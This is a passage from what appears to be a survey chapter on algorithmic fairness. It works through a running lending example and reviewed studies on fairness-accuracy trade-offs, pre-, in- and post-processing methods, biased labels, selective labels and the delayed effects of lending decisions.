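Other researchers have found much smaller losses of accuracy or profit. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes with limited resources in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. By adjusting decisions after training, they greatly reduced disparities without an appreciable loss of accuracy. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2022), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, used real credit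 data to compare the lender's profit under different fairness methods. They concluded that a lender could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

The running example shows how such different results can all be correct. In the table below, the applicants and their scores stay the same, and only the cost of a default changes.

| Share of profit lost | A default costs 1 | A default costs 3 |
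|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 2.6% | 23% |
| Equalized odds | 2.6% | 49% |
| Demographic parity | 5.9% | 31% |

When a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the loss from demographic parity rises from 0.0125 to 0.025 per applicant. Unconstrained profit falls from 0.2125 to 0.081, so the loss is a much larger share of it. Lenders have thin margins and lose a lot on defaults, which helps explain the high costs in the credit-score study. The ranking of the criteria also varies, with equalized odds reducing profit most in the right-hand column and demographic parity reducing it most for Hardt's lender.

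The distance between the groups' scores affects the loss of utility even more. If group 1's scores were only 0.1 higher than group 0's, instead of 0.2, demographic parity would reduce utility by a quarter as much. Allowing a small departure from exact equality also makes the loss much smaller. The high estimates from Broward County and the credit scores are for exact equality, while Kozodoi and his co-authors describe reducing unfairness to a reasonable level. Combining criteria increases the loss, as it did in Jiang and Dobriban's experiments.

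A programme that must fill a fixed number of places cannot respond to a fairness constraint by helping fewer people, so the only loss comes from replacing some borderline candidates with others. Suppose the bank in the running example has a quota of 30%. With a single cutoff, 80.1% of its borrowers repay, and the true positive rates are 32% in group 0 and 59% in group 1. Equal opportunity brings both rates to 47%, and the share of borrowers who repay falls only to 78.8%.

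A study could easily miss a difference of that size. If the bank selects 500 people, imposing equal opportunity replaces about 82 of them, and six or seven fewer of those selected repay. That difference is about the standard error of the comparison, so a finding of no appreciable loss doesn't rule out a small one.

The choice of units can also make the same loss look large or small. Suppose that 10% of the defendants released in Broward County would commit a violent crime. A 9% rise in violent crime then means releasing 0.63 more offenders per 100 defendants. The 30 detained defendants would include 0.63 fewer offenders, so the share of detainees who would have offended falls by about two percentage points. A newspaper could report this as a 9% increase in violent crime, and a machine-learning paper could report it as a two-point loss of precision.

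### Estimating the best achievable trade-off

An experiment measures the loss from a particular method, which can be larger than the constraint requires. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, try to estimate the minimum loss directly. They use only each person's group and a soft label, which is a probability that Y = 1 instead of a recorded yes or no. They need no features and train no classifier.

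The calculation uses the cutoff formulas for demographic parity and equal opportunity. For a given multiplier λ, it sets the cutoffs using group sizes and base rates from half of the records, then estimates the error rate and the gap on the other half. A person with a soft label of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the expected number of errors if approved and 0.7 if rejected, so the calculation doesn't need observed outcomes. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the frontier.

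Under demographic parity, the search never has to try a λ above the larger group's share of the population. That share is 0.5 in the running example, and the cutoffs reach 0 and 1 when λ equals it. The paper also proves that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. According to its bounds, the number of records sufficient to estimate the cutoffs grows with the square of λ, so strict constraints need more data than mild ones.

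The researchers tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities, on photographs with probabilities taken from many people's answers, and on US census income data. They compared the estimated limit with four existing methods, including the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. Three of the four always had higher error rates than the limit at the same gap. The fourth, MIFPO, usually had error rates below the limit under demographic parity, which should be impossible for a real classifier. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO computes a different lower bound, not the best achievable trade-off.

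Some methods also failed to reach the lowest possible error rate when the constraint was too loose to matter. The paper suggests they may be overfitting. In that case, some of the error that seems to come from the fairness constraint is due to imperfect training, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

The accuracy of the estimated limit depends on the soft labels, which for the census data came from a logistic regression. If such a model were overconfident and gave a score of 0.9 to people who have Y = 1 only 70% of the time, the method would estimate a 10% error rate among them instead of 30%, and the limit would be too low to attain. The limit also applies only to classifiers that use the same information as the probabilities, so a bank that collects better features can do better. So far the method covers only two groups and rules that are allowed to use group membership.

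### Equal in theory, different in practice

In theory, a bank with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model has no reason to prefer one approach. Zeng and colleagues prove that resampling the data, changing the penalties for errors during training and adjusting the cutoffs afterwards all lead to the same optimal rule. They checked this in a simulation with 10,000 training records and 5,000 test records, where logistic regression can represent the optimal rule exactly. The table shows accuracy under demographic parity.

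| Permitted gap | Best possible | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 10 points | 73.6% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 20 points | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 30 points | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

The three approaches gave slightly different results with neural networks trained on real data. On the census income data, with no gap permitted, the average gap on new records was 0.8 percentage points after pre-processing, 1.7 after in-processing and 0.6 after post-processing. The in-processing result also varied the most between repetitions.

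Zeng and her co-authors then compared their methods with six earlier ones, two of each type, on the census data, COMPAS and a law school dataset. The earlier methods included Feldman's rank repair, adversarial training and the optimal-transport method. They repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits and report that their methods "compare favorably" with the others. This supports deriving a method from the optimal rule, whatever stage it acts at. But they were testing methods they had designed, on three standard datasets, so the comparison cannot settle which stage is best.

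### Unprocessing

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies two common errors in comparisons between the three approaches. Hardt helped introduce post-processing for equalized odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it.

The first error is comparing methods at different tolerances. Researchers usually applied post-processing to achieve exact equality, while other methods left some gap between groups. Closing the last part of that gap reduces utility the most, so post-processing looked worse than it was. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that finds the best post-processed rule for any tolerance under equalized odds.

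The second error is to compare methods built on different models. Suppose a model with a built-in constraint is right 80% of the time with a five-point gap, and an ordinary model with adjusted cutoffs is right 79% of the time with the same gap. The first model's extra point of accuracy may come from better scores, perhaps because it had more training time, rather than from in-processing itself.

To test whether a constrained model has better scores than an ordinary one, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" it. They keep its scores and choose the cutoff in each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If this raises its accuracy to 84%, while the ordinary model reaches only 82% without a constraint, the constrained model has the better scores. Its built-in constraint should then be compared with new cutoffs on its own scores. On the records used to choose them, the new cutoffs cannot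 do worse, because the model's original cutoff is one of the options.

Cruz and Hardt tested whether the scores that are best without a constraint are also best with one. They used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and moving house. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. The researchers repeated the five tasks with only the two largest groups and added a smaller survey of medical spending, for a total of 11 tasks.

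For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method. The learning methods were logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The fairness methods included fair representations and the reductions method. The procedure had four steps:

1. They trained all 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
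2. They unprocessed every model on another 20% and picked the one with the highest accuracy, without looking at fairness.
3. They found the best cutoffs for that one model at every tolerance, in steps of one percentage point.
4. They compared the resulting rules with all the original models on the last 20%.

On every task, the single post-processed model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Among the other methods, the reductions method and a constrained form of gradient boosting gave the best trade-offs, though the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. The two pre-processing methods did poorly, and fair representations achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy.

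Fairness methods were still useful. On three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a pre- or in-processing method combined with gradient boosting. These methods had produced better scores, possibly because they used more computation, and adjusting the cutoffs then gave the best trade-off. An experiment can therefore find that a fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy, or even raises it, because the constrained model may be better trained than the unconstrained one.

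The result agrees with Hardt et al.'s theorem that post-processing is nearly optimal when the scores are close to the true probabilities. Gradient boosting on millions of records probably produces such scores. Woodworth's counterexamples, in which a model discards information that a fair rule needs, did not show up in these data.

The study covers only equalized odds and tabular data (records with a fixed set of columns). Its datasets are much larger than most in the field. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of errors in how the data were gathered and measured. They also left out a popular German credit dataset because it has only 1,000 records, dates from the 1970s and does not reliably record sex. Many other comparisons, including those of Zeng and colleagues, still rely on COMPAS.

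### Later comparisons

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Wilms and Heitz agree with Cruz and Hardt in one case, finding that group-specific cutoffs on an ordinary model's scores clearly beat the in-processing method PF-SMG on census income data. Sakata and Fukuchi partly disagree. They compared the plug-in rule of Zeng and colleagues with two in-processing methods, EPO and FairBiNN, under demographic parity on two face-photograph datasets and two tabular ones. The scores below measure the area of accuracy and fairness that each method's results cover, so higher is better.

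| Dataset | Post-processing | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Census income | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

Post-processing comes first on the census data, second on CelebA and last on COMPAS and UTKFace. The differences on COMPAS are no larger than the typical variation between the five runs. FairBiNN's lead on UTKFace is clearer and is the best evidence here that in-processing can help with images, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. But the researchers did not unprocess the models, so some of the lead could come from FairBiNN's model producing better scores.

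A second measure in the same paper penalises methods that produce poor results at some settings. On that measure, post-processing beat both in-processing methods on all four datasets. The in-processing methods found some very good trade-offs but also some bad ones, and each trade-off required training a separate model. A bank will care more about the second measure than the first unless it can train many models and discard the bad ones.

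Kozodoi and his co-authors also favoured in-processing, which they found to offer a good balance between profit and fairness in credit scoring. They measured profit instead of accuracy, so their finding does not directly contradict Cruz and Hardt's.

### Choosing an approach

The practical differences lie mostly in what each approach requires and how it goes wrong.

| | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
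|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training records, and for some methods every new applicant's data | Training records and training code | Scores, groups and a sample of outcomes |
| Best guarantee | Resampling gives the optimal rule if the later user's goal is known and the model is flexible; fair representations ensure demographic parity for any user | The reductions method comes close to the best lottery over a limited family of models | Nearly optimal if the scores are close to the true probabilities |
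| Use of group membership | To change the data, and often to transform new applicants' features | In training; some methods also need it for each decision | For each decision, in most methods |
| Typical failure | A gap remains on the original population, or useful information is lost | The gap reappears on new data, or training is slow or unstable | The model has discarded information that a fair rule needs |

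Post-processing needs the least data of the three approaches. Hardt and his co-authors point out that choosing the cutoffs requires only aggregate statistics, so an organisation could do it without exposing individual records.

For a bank that has plenty of tabular data and may use group membership, the evidence favours training the most accurate model possible and then adjusting the cutoffs. The evidence is less useful to a US lender that may not use race in its decisions, because the best-performing method in Cruz and Hardt's study sets a separate cutoff for each racial group. That lender has to choose between an attribute-blind cutoff rule and a model trained under a constraint, and none of these benchmarks compares the two under that restriction.

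## When labels are biased, outcomes are missing or effects are delayed

The results so far assume that the bank's records correctly show who repaid, that they cover every kind of applicant, and that current decisions do not change future applicants. If one of these assumptions fails, the bank can still compute an optimal rule, but for a different problem from the one it faces.

### Biased labels

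Label bias is a mismatch between the outcome a decision maker cares about and the outcome recorded in its data. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. For example, a court wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests and convictions. In the United States, police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug crimes than white people who commit the same offences, so a model trained on arrest data for these crimes can overstate minority defendants' risk.

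Hospitals have a similar problem when they use a patient's medical costs to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied this in an algorithm that refers patients to a programme of extra care. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) repeat part of that analysis in an expanded version of the 2018 paper. Among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions, probably because they had worse access to care.

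To see how label bias affects the optimum, suppose the bank in the running example mistakenly records a quarter of group 0's repaid loans as defaults, whatever the borrower's score. A group 0 applicant with a true score of 0.6 then has a recorded score of 0.45. For this group, the bank's cutoff of 0.5 on recorded scores is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.67 on true scores, so the bank rejects many applicants who would have been profitable.

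| | Correct records, no constraint | Biased records, no constraint | Biased records, equal opportunity | Biased records, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs on the true score (group 0, group 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.66 |
| Selection rates | 37.5%, 62.5% | 16.7%, 62.5% | 40.0%, 47.4% | 42.9%, 42.9% |
| Utility calculated from the records | 0.2125 | 0.1646 | 0.1391 | 0.1286 |
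| True utility | 0.2125 | 0.1951 | 0.2031 | 0.1959 |

A calibration check would not reveal the fault, because the recorded scores match the recorded outcomes. According to the bank's records, the equal opportunity constraint reduces its utility by about 15%, but its actual utility rises by 4% because the constraint partly corrects for the fault.

Equal opportunity works here because the fault affects repayers at random. The correctly recorded repayers have the same distribution of scores as all repayers, so the bank measures true positive rates correctly even though it mismeasures its utility. It would also mismeasure false positive rates, because many of group 0's recorded defaulters in fact repaid.

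### When a constraint recovers the best rule

In the running example, the constraint recovers only part of the loss. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give conditions under which the constraint recovers the whole loss. They assume that the most accurate rule approves the same share of both groups and is equally likely to be wrong about every person. The groups therefore have equal base rates, and this rule satisfies equal opportunity.

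Suppose there are 300 applicants in group 1 and 100 in group 0. Half of each group has strong features, and 80% of these applicants would repay. Of those with weak features, 20% would. The best rule approves the strong half of each group and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the records show half of group 0's repayers as defaulters:

| Group 0 | Would repay | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
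|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong applicants | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 weak applicants | 10 | 5 | 45 |

A model trained on these records rejects all of group 0, because this produces 25 recorded errors while the best rule produces 35. Its true accuracy over both groups is 72.5%. Under equal opportunity, a bank that rejects everyone in group 0 must also reject everyone in group 1, which adds 90 errors there. The best rule now has the fewest recorded errors, and true accuracy returns to 80%.

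Blum and Stangl also allow some of group 0's records to be missing. Let e be the best rule's error rate, k₊ and k₋ the shares of group 0's repayers and defaulters who remain in the data, and m the share of those repayers whom the records show as defaulters. As before, n_0 and n_1 are the groups' shares of the population. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

n_1(1 − 2e) + n_0[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₊ − e·k₋] > 0 and

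n_1(1 − 2e) + n_0[(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2m)k₊] > 0.

The first condition means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it has fewer than approving everyone. Only these two comparisons are needed, because recorded errors change linearly as a rule moves from the best one towards either extreme. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias if group 0 makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

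Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds recovers the best rule when repayers are missing from the data but not when they are mislabelled. With mislabelling, the best rule in the example has a recorded false positive rate of 40% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, so equalized odds rules it out. Demographic parity fails when repayers are missing, because the best rule then approves a smaller share of the recorded members of group 0. It recovers the best rule in the example when repayers are mislabelled, because mislabelling does not change anyone's features and the rule still approves half of each group. Blum and Stangl, however, say that demographic parity also fails under mislabelling.

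Reweighting the data to equalise the recorded base rates corrects for mislabelling or missing outcomes alone, but can fail when both occur. Suppose group 0 has 30 repayers and 90 defaulters, but two thirds of the defaulters are missing from the data and half of the repayers are mislabelled as defaulters. The records then show 15 repayers and 45 defaulters. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so reweighting leaves the data unchanged.

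*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, distributions and families of models. The equal opportunity result requires the most accurate classifier in the family to be fair and robust, and the bias to stay within certain limits.

The bank cannot check from its records whether the best rule is fair. The same table could come from accurate records of a group in which only 20 of the 50 strong applicants would repay, and the constraint would then add 10 errors instead of removing 30. Blum and Stangl therefore rely on outside evidence of equal base rates, such as surveys showing that groups with very different arrest rates commit some offences equally often.

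### Missing outcomes

A bank can't learn whether people would repay a loan unless it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors face it too, since they often know for certain whether patients have a disease only if they tested them.

Missing outcomes distort scores when past decisions depended on something the data do not contain. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and 50 would repay. A loan officer interviews them and approves 40, of whom 30 repay. A model trained on those 40 gives everyone with that record a score of 75% instead of 50%. If officers were more selective with one group, that group's scores are inflated more. If past decisions depended only on the recorded features, the scores are correct for types of applicant the bank has approved before, but the bank has no repayment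 data on the types it always rejected.

Missing outcomes distort true positive rates more. The bank observes repayment only for people it lent to, so the measured rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal opportunity measured this way always appears to hold.

Testing a new rule on past borrowers is also misleading. Suppose the bank in the running example has used a cutoff of 0.5 and is considering raising it to 0.6. Among past borrowers who repaid, the new rule approves 72% in group 0 and 85% in group 1. Among all applicants who would repay, it approves 44% and 67%, so the true gap is 23 percentage points, not 13. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies of credit algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both accuracy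 and fairness. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on outcomes. Predictive parity also avoids it for the rule currently in use, because it concerns only people who received a loan.

There are several remedies:

- **Imputation.** The bank predicts the missing outcomes and treats the predictions as data. Errors then affect the measured gap. Under the running example's unconstrained rule, 25% of rejected applicants in group 0 would repay. If the bank predicts 15%, the group's true positive rate appears to be 72% instead of 61%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 17 points to 6.
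- **Weighting.** Each borrower counts for more the less likely people with the same features were to get a loan. This works only if everyone had some chance of approval and the data record everything that influenced the decision. If the chance was tiny, a few borrowers dominate the estimate.
- **Exploration.** The bank lends to some rejected applicants at random. In the running example, approving 5% of them would cost 0.0106 per applicant, or 5% of the bank's utility. A court can hardly release defendants by lottery, but differences between judges can partly substitute for one, because a strict judge detains people whom a lenient judge releases.
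- **Bounds.** The bank reports a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites a general method. If the bank assumes only that rejected applicants repay no more often than approved ones, it can conclude that group 0's true positive rate lies between 37.5% and 100%. This is honest but leaves open whether the rule is fair.

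Valdrighi and colleagues combine imputation, weighting and exploration in a learning algorithm. They show that the true gap in accuracy stays within a given tolerance if the measured gap and the bias from imputation are each at most half that tolerance. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm did about as well on fairness and performance as one with access to every outcome.

### Lending that changes later credit scores

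Even with perfect records, a loan can change the borrower's prospects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of this process. Someone with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the credit score by c₊ points, default lowers it by c₋ points, and rejection leaves it unchanged. The expected change for a borrower is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

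A group's average change is the sum of these expected changes over its borrowers, divided by the number of people in the group. As the bank lends to more of the group, starting with those most likely to repay, this average first rises and then falls.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected credit score. This is plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, lending without a fairness constraint never lowers a group's average credit score. Adding the constraint can raise the average further, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how much it increases lending.

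In the version of the running example where a default costs the bank three times what a repaid loan earns, the bank's unconstrained cutoff is a repayment probability of 0.75. Suppose that repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 110. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose probability of repayment is above 110/160, or about 0.69. The table shows the average change in score for group 0, in points.

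| Group 0's share of applicants | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.88 | +1.17 | +1.13 |
| 20% | +0.88 | +0.73 | +0.32 |
| 5% | +0.88 | +0.43 | −0.36 |

Both constraints help group 0 when the groups are the same size. When group 0 is small and group 1 is large, the bank loses less profit by lowering group 0's cutoff a long way than by rejecting profitable applicants in group 1. Under demographic parity, so many of the new borrowers then default that group 0's average credit score falls.

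Equal opportunity is gentler than demographic parity here because the two groups' score distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Liu and colleagues prove that, for such groups and under mild further conditions, there are population shares at which demographic parity lowers the average and equal opportunity raises it. In other populations equal opportunity is the one that causes harm, so neither criterion is better in general. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, as in the earlier example from Ben-Porat and colleagues.

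The paper proposes maximising the disadvantaged group's average credit score directly, subject to a limit on the bank's loss. In the example, the bank would lower group 0's cutoff to 0.69 and leave group 1's unchanged. Group 0 would gain 1.27 points, more than under either constraint. With groups of equal size, the bank would lose 0.005 per applicant, compared with 0.025 under demographic parity. But the approach requires a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers.

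In this model, label bias strengthens the case for a constraint. If the bank underestimates group 0's credit scores, it lends the group too little, so a constraint can increase lending further before it does harm.

### Later rounds and strategic responses

Other researchers study populations over longer periods. In the example that motivates *FairSense* (2025), a lending system satisfies demographic parity at first, but a feedback loop then lowers one group's credit scores. Some models in the survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) also let the groups change in size as customers leave and new ones arrive.

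Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer rule is also better for the lender after one round of such changes. Consider an applicant with a score of 0.5 in the original running example, on whom the bank expects to break even. Suppose repayment raises the score to 0.6 and default lowers it to 0.4. If the bank lends, the applicant has a 50% chance of returning with a score of 0.6, and a second loan would then bring an expected profit of 0.2. If the score falls to 0.4, the bank refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. Lending now therefore adds 0.1 to the bank's expected profit in the next round, compared with rejecting the applicant.

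A bank that maximises only immediate profit thus sets its cutoff too high. The paper proves that some concern for fairness then benefits both sides if fairness means improving the worst-off group's position, because such a rule never raises anyone's cutoff. A rule that equalises the groups raises the advantaged group's cutoff, so the bank benefits only if it gains more from one group than it loses from the other. This comparison covers only the second round, but the first-round loss is very small close to the cutoff.

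This is an argument for looking ahead more than for fairness, because a bank that valued future business would lower the cutoff for both groups without any constraint. The choice of utility also matters. A decision maker that maximises accuracy benefits when a default lowers a borrower's repayment probability from 0.5 to 0.4, because it can then predict the next outcome correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a gain for the decision maker is therefore not evidence that applicants are better off.

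People may also change their behaviour in response to a rule. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a labour-market model, published by Hu and Chen in 2018, in which group-specific thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in education until the thresholds are no longer needed. The conflict between common fairness criteria depends on unequal base rates, and Somerstep and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effects of decisions can remove that conflict.

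### Better data or a constraint?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness constraints cannot generally fix these problems. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group, so a gap between groups is poor evidence of bad data, and closing it does not improve the data. Suppose a court detains 30 of the 100 defendants in a group who would not reoffend. Police then start arresting low-risk members of the group for minor drug offences. If this adds 50 defendants, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all, the false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%. The group appears to be treated better, although more of its members have been arrested.

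They recommend fixing each fault directly. A court can predict arrests for violent crime, which have a racial distribution in line with victims' reports. If past drug arrests are a biased feature but the outcome is accurate, a model that includes race can learn to give those arrests less weight for Black defendants. A hospital can predict health instead of cost or, better still, estimate how much each patient would benefit from the programme.

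The care programme is their strongest example. Using data modelled on the hospital's records, Corbett-Davies and colleagues filled about 1,000 places with the patients most likely to have high costs. Of those selected, 758 did have high costs and 205 were Black. Equalising false negative rates reduced these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of high-cost patients among them than among other patients. Equalising the rates therefore meant setting a higher threshold for Black patients, which nearly halved their places even though the cost data already understated their need. Among women aged 25 to 34, the same constraint increased the number of Black patients selected.

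A constraint can make label bias worse, as in the example, or correct it, as in Blum and Stangl's result. The effect depends on whether the best rule for the true outcome would satisfy the constraint. Someone who imposes equal opportunity to correct biased records should therefore have a reason to believe that this rule would satisfy it.

Supporters of constraints can reply that a lender or court often has to decide before better data exist. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors accept that collecting suitable data may be too expensive in the short run. Meanwhile, a single cutoff on the recorded scores assumes that the records are right, so it is not a neutral choice.

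In the mislabelling example, equal opportunity raises the bank's utility by 0.0080 per applicant if the fault exists and lowers it by 0.0255 if the records are correct. A bank that cares only about utility should therefore impose the constraint only when it is at least 76% sure of the fault. It could do better still without the constraint, by raising group 0's scores in proportion to its confidence that the fault exists, which maximises expected utility. The case for the constraint is stronger when nobody can estimate the size of the bias, or when a regulator does not trust the bank to estimate it.
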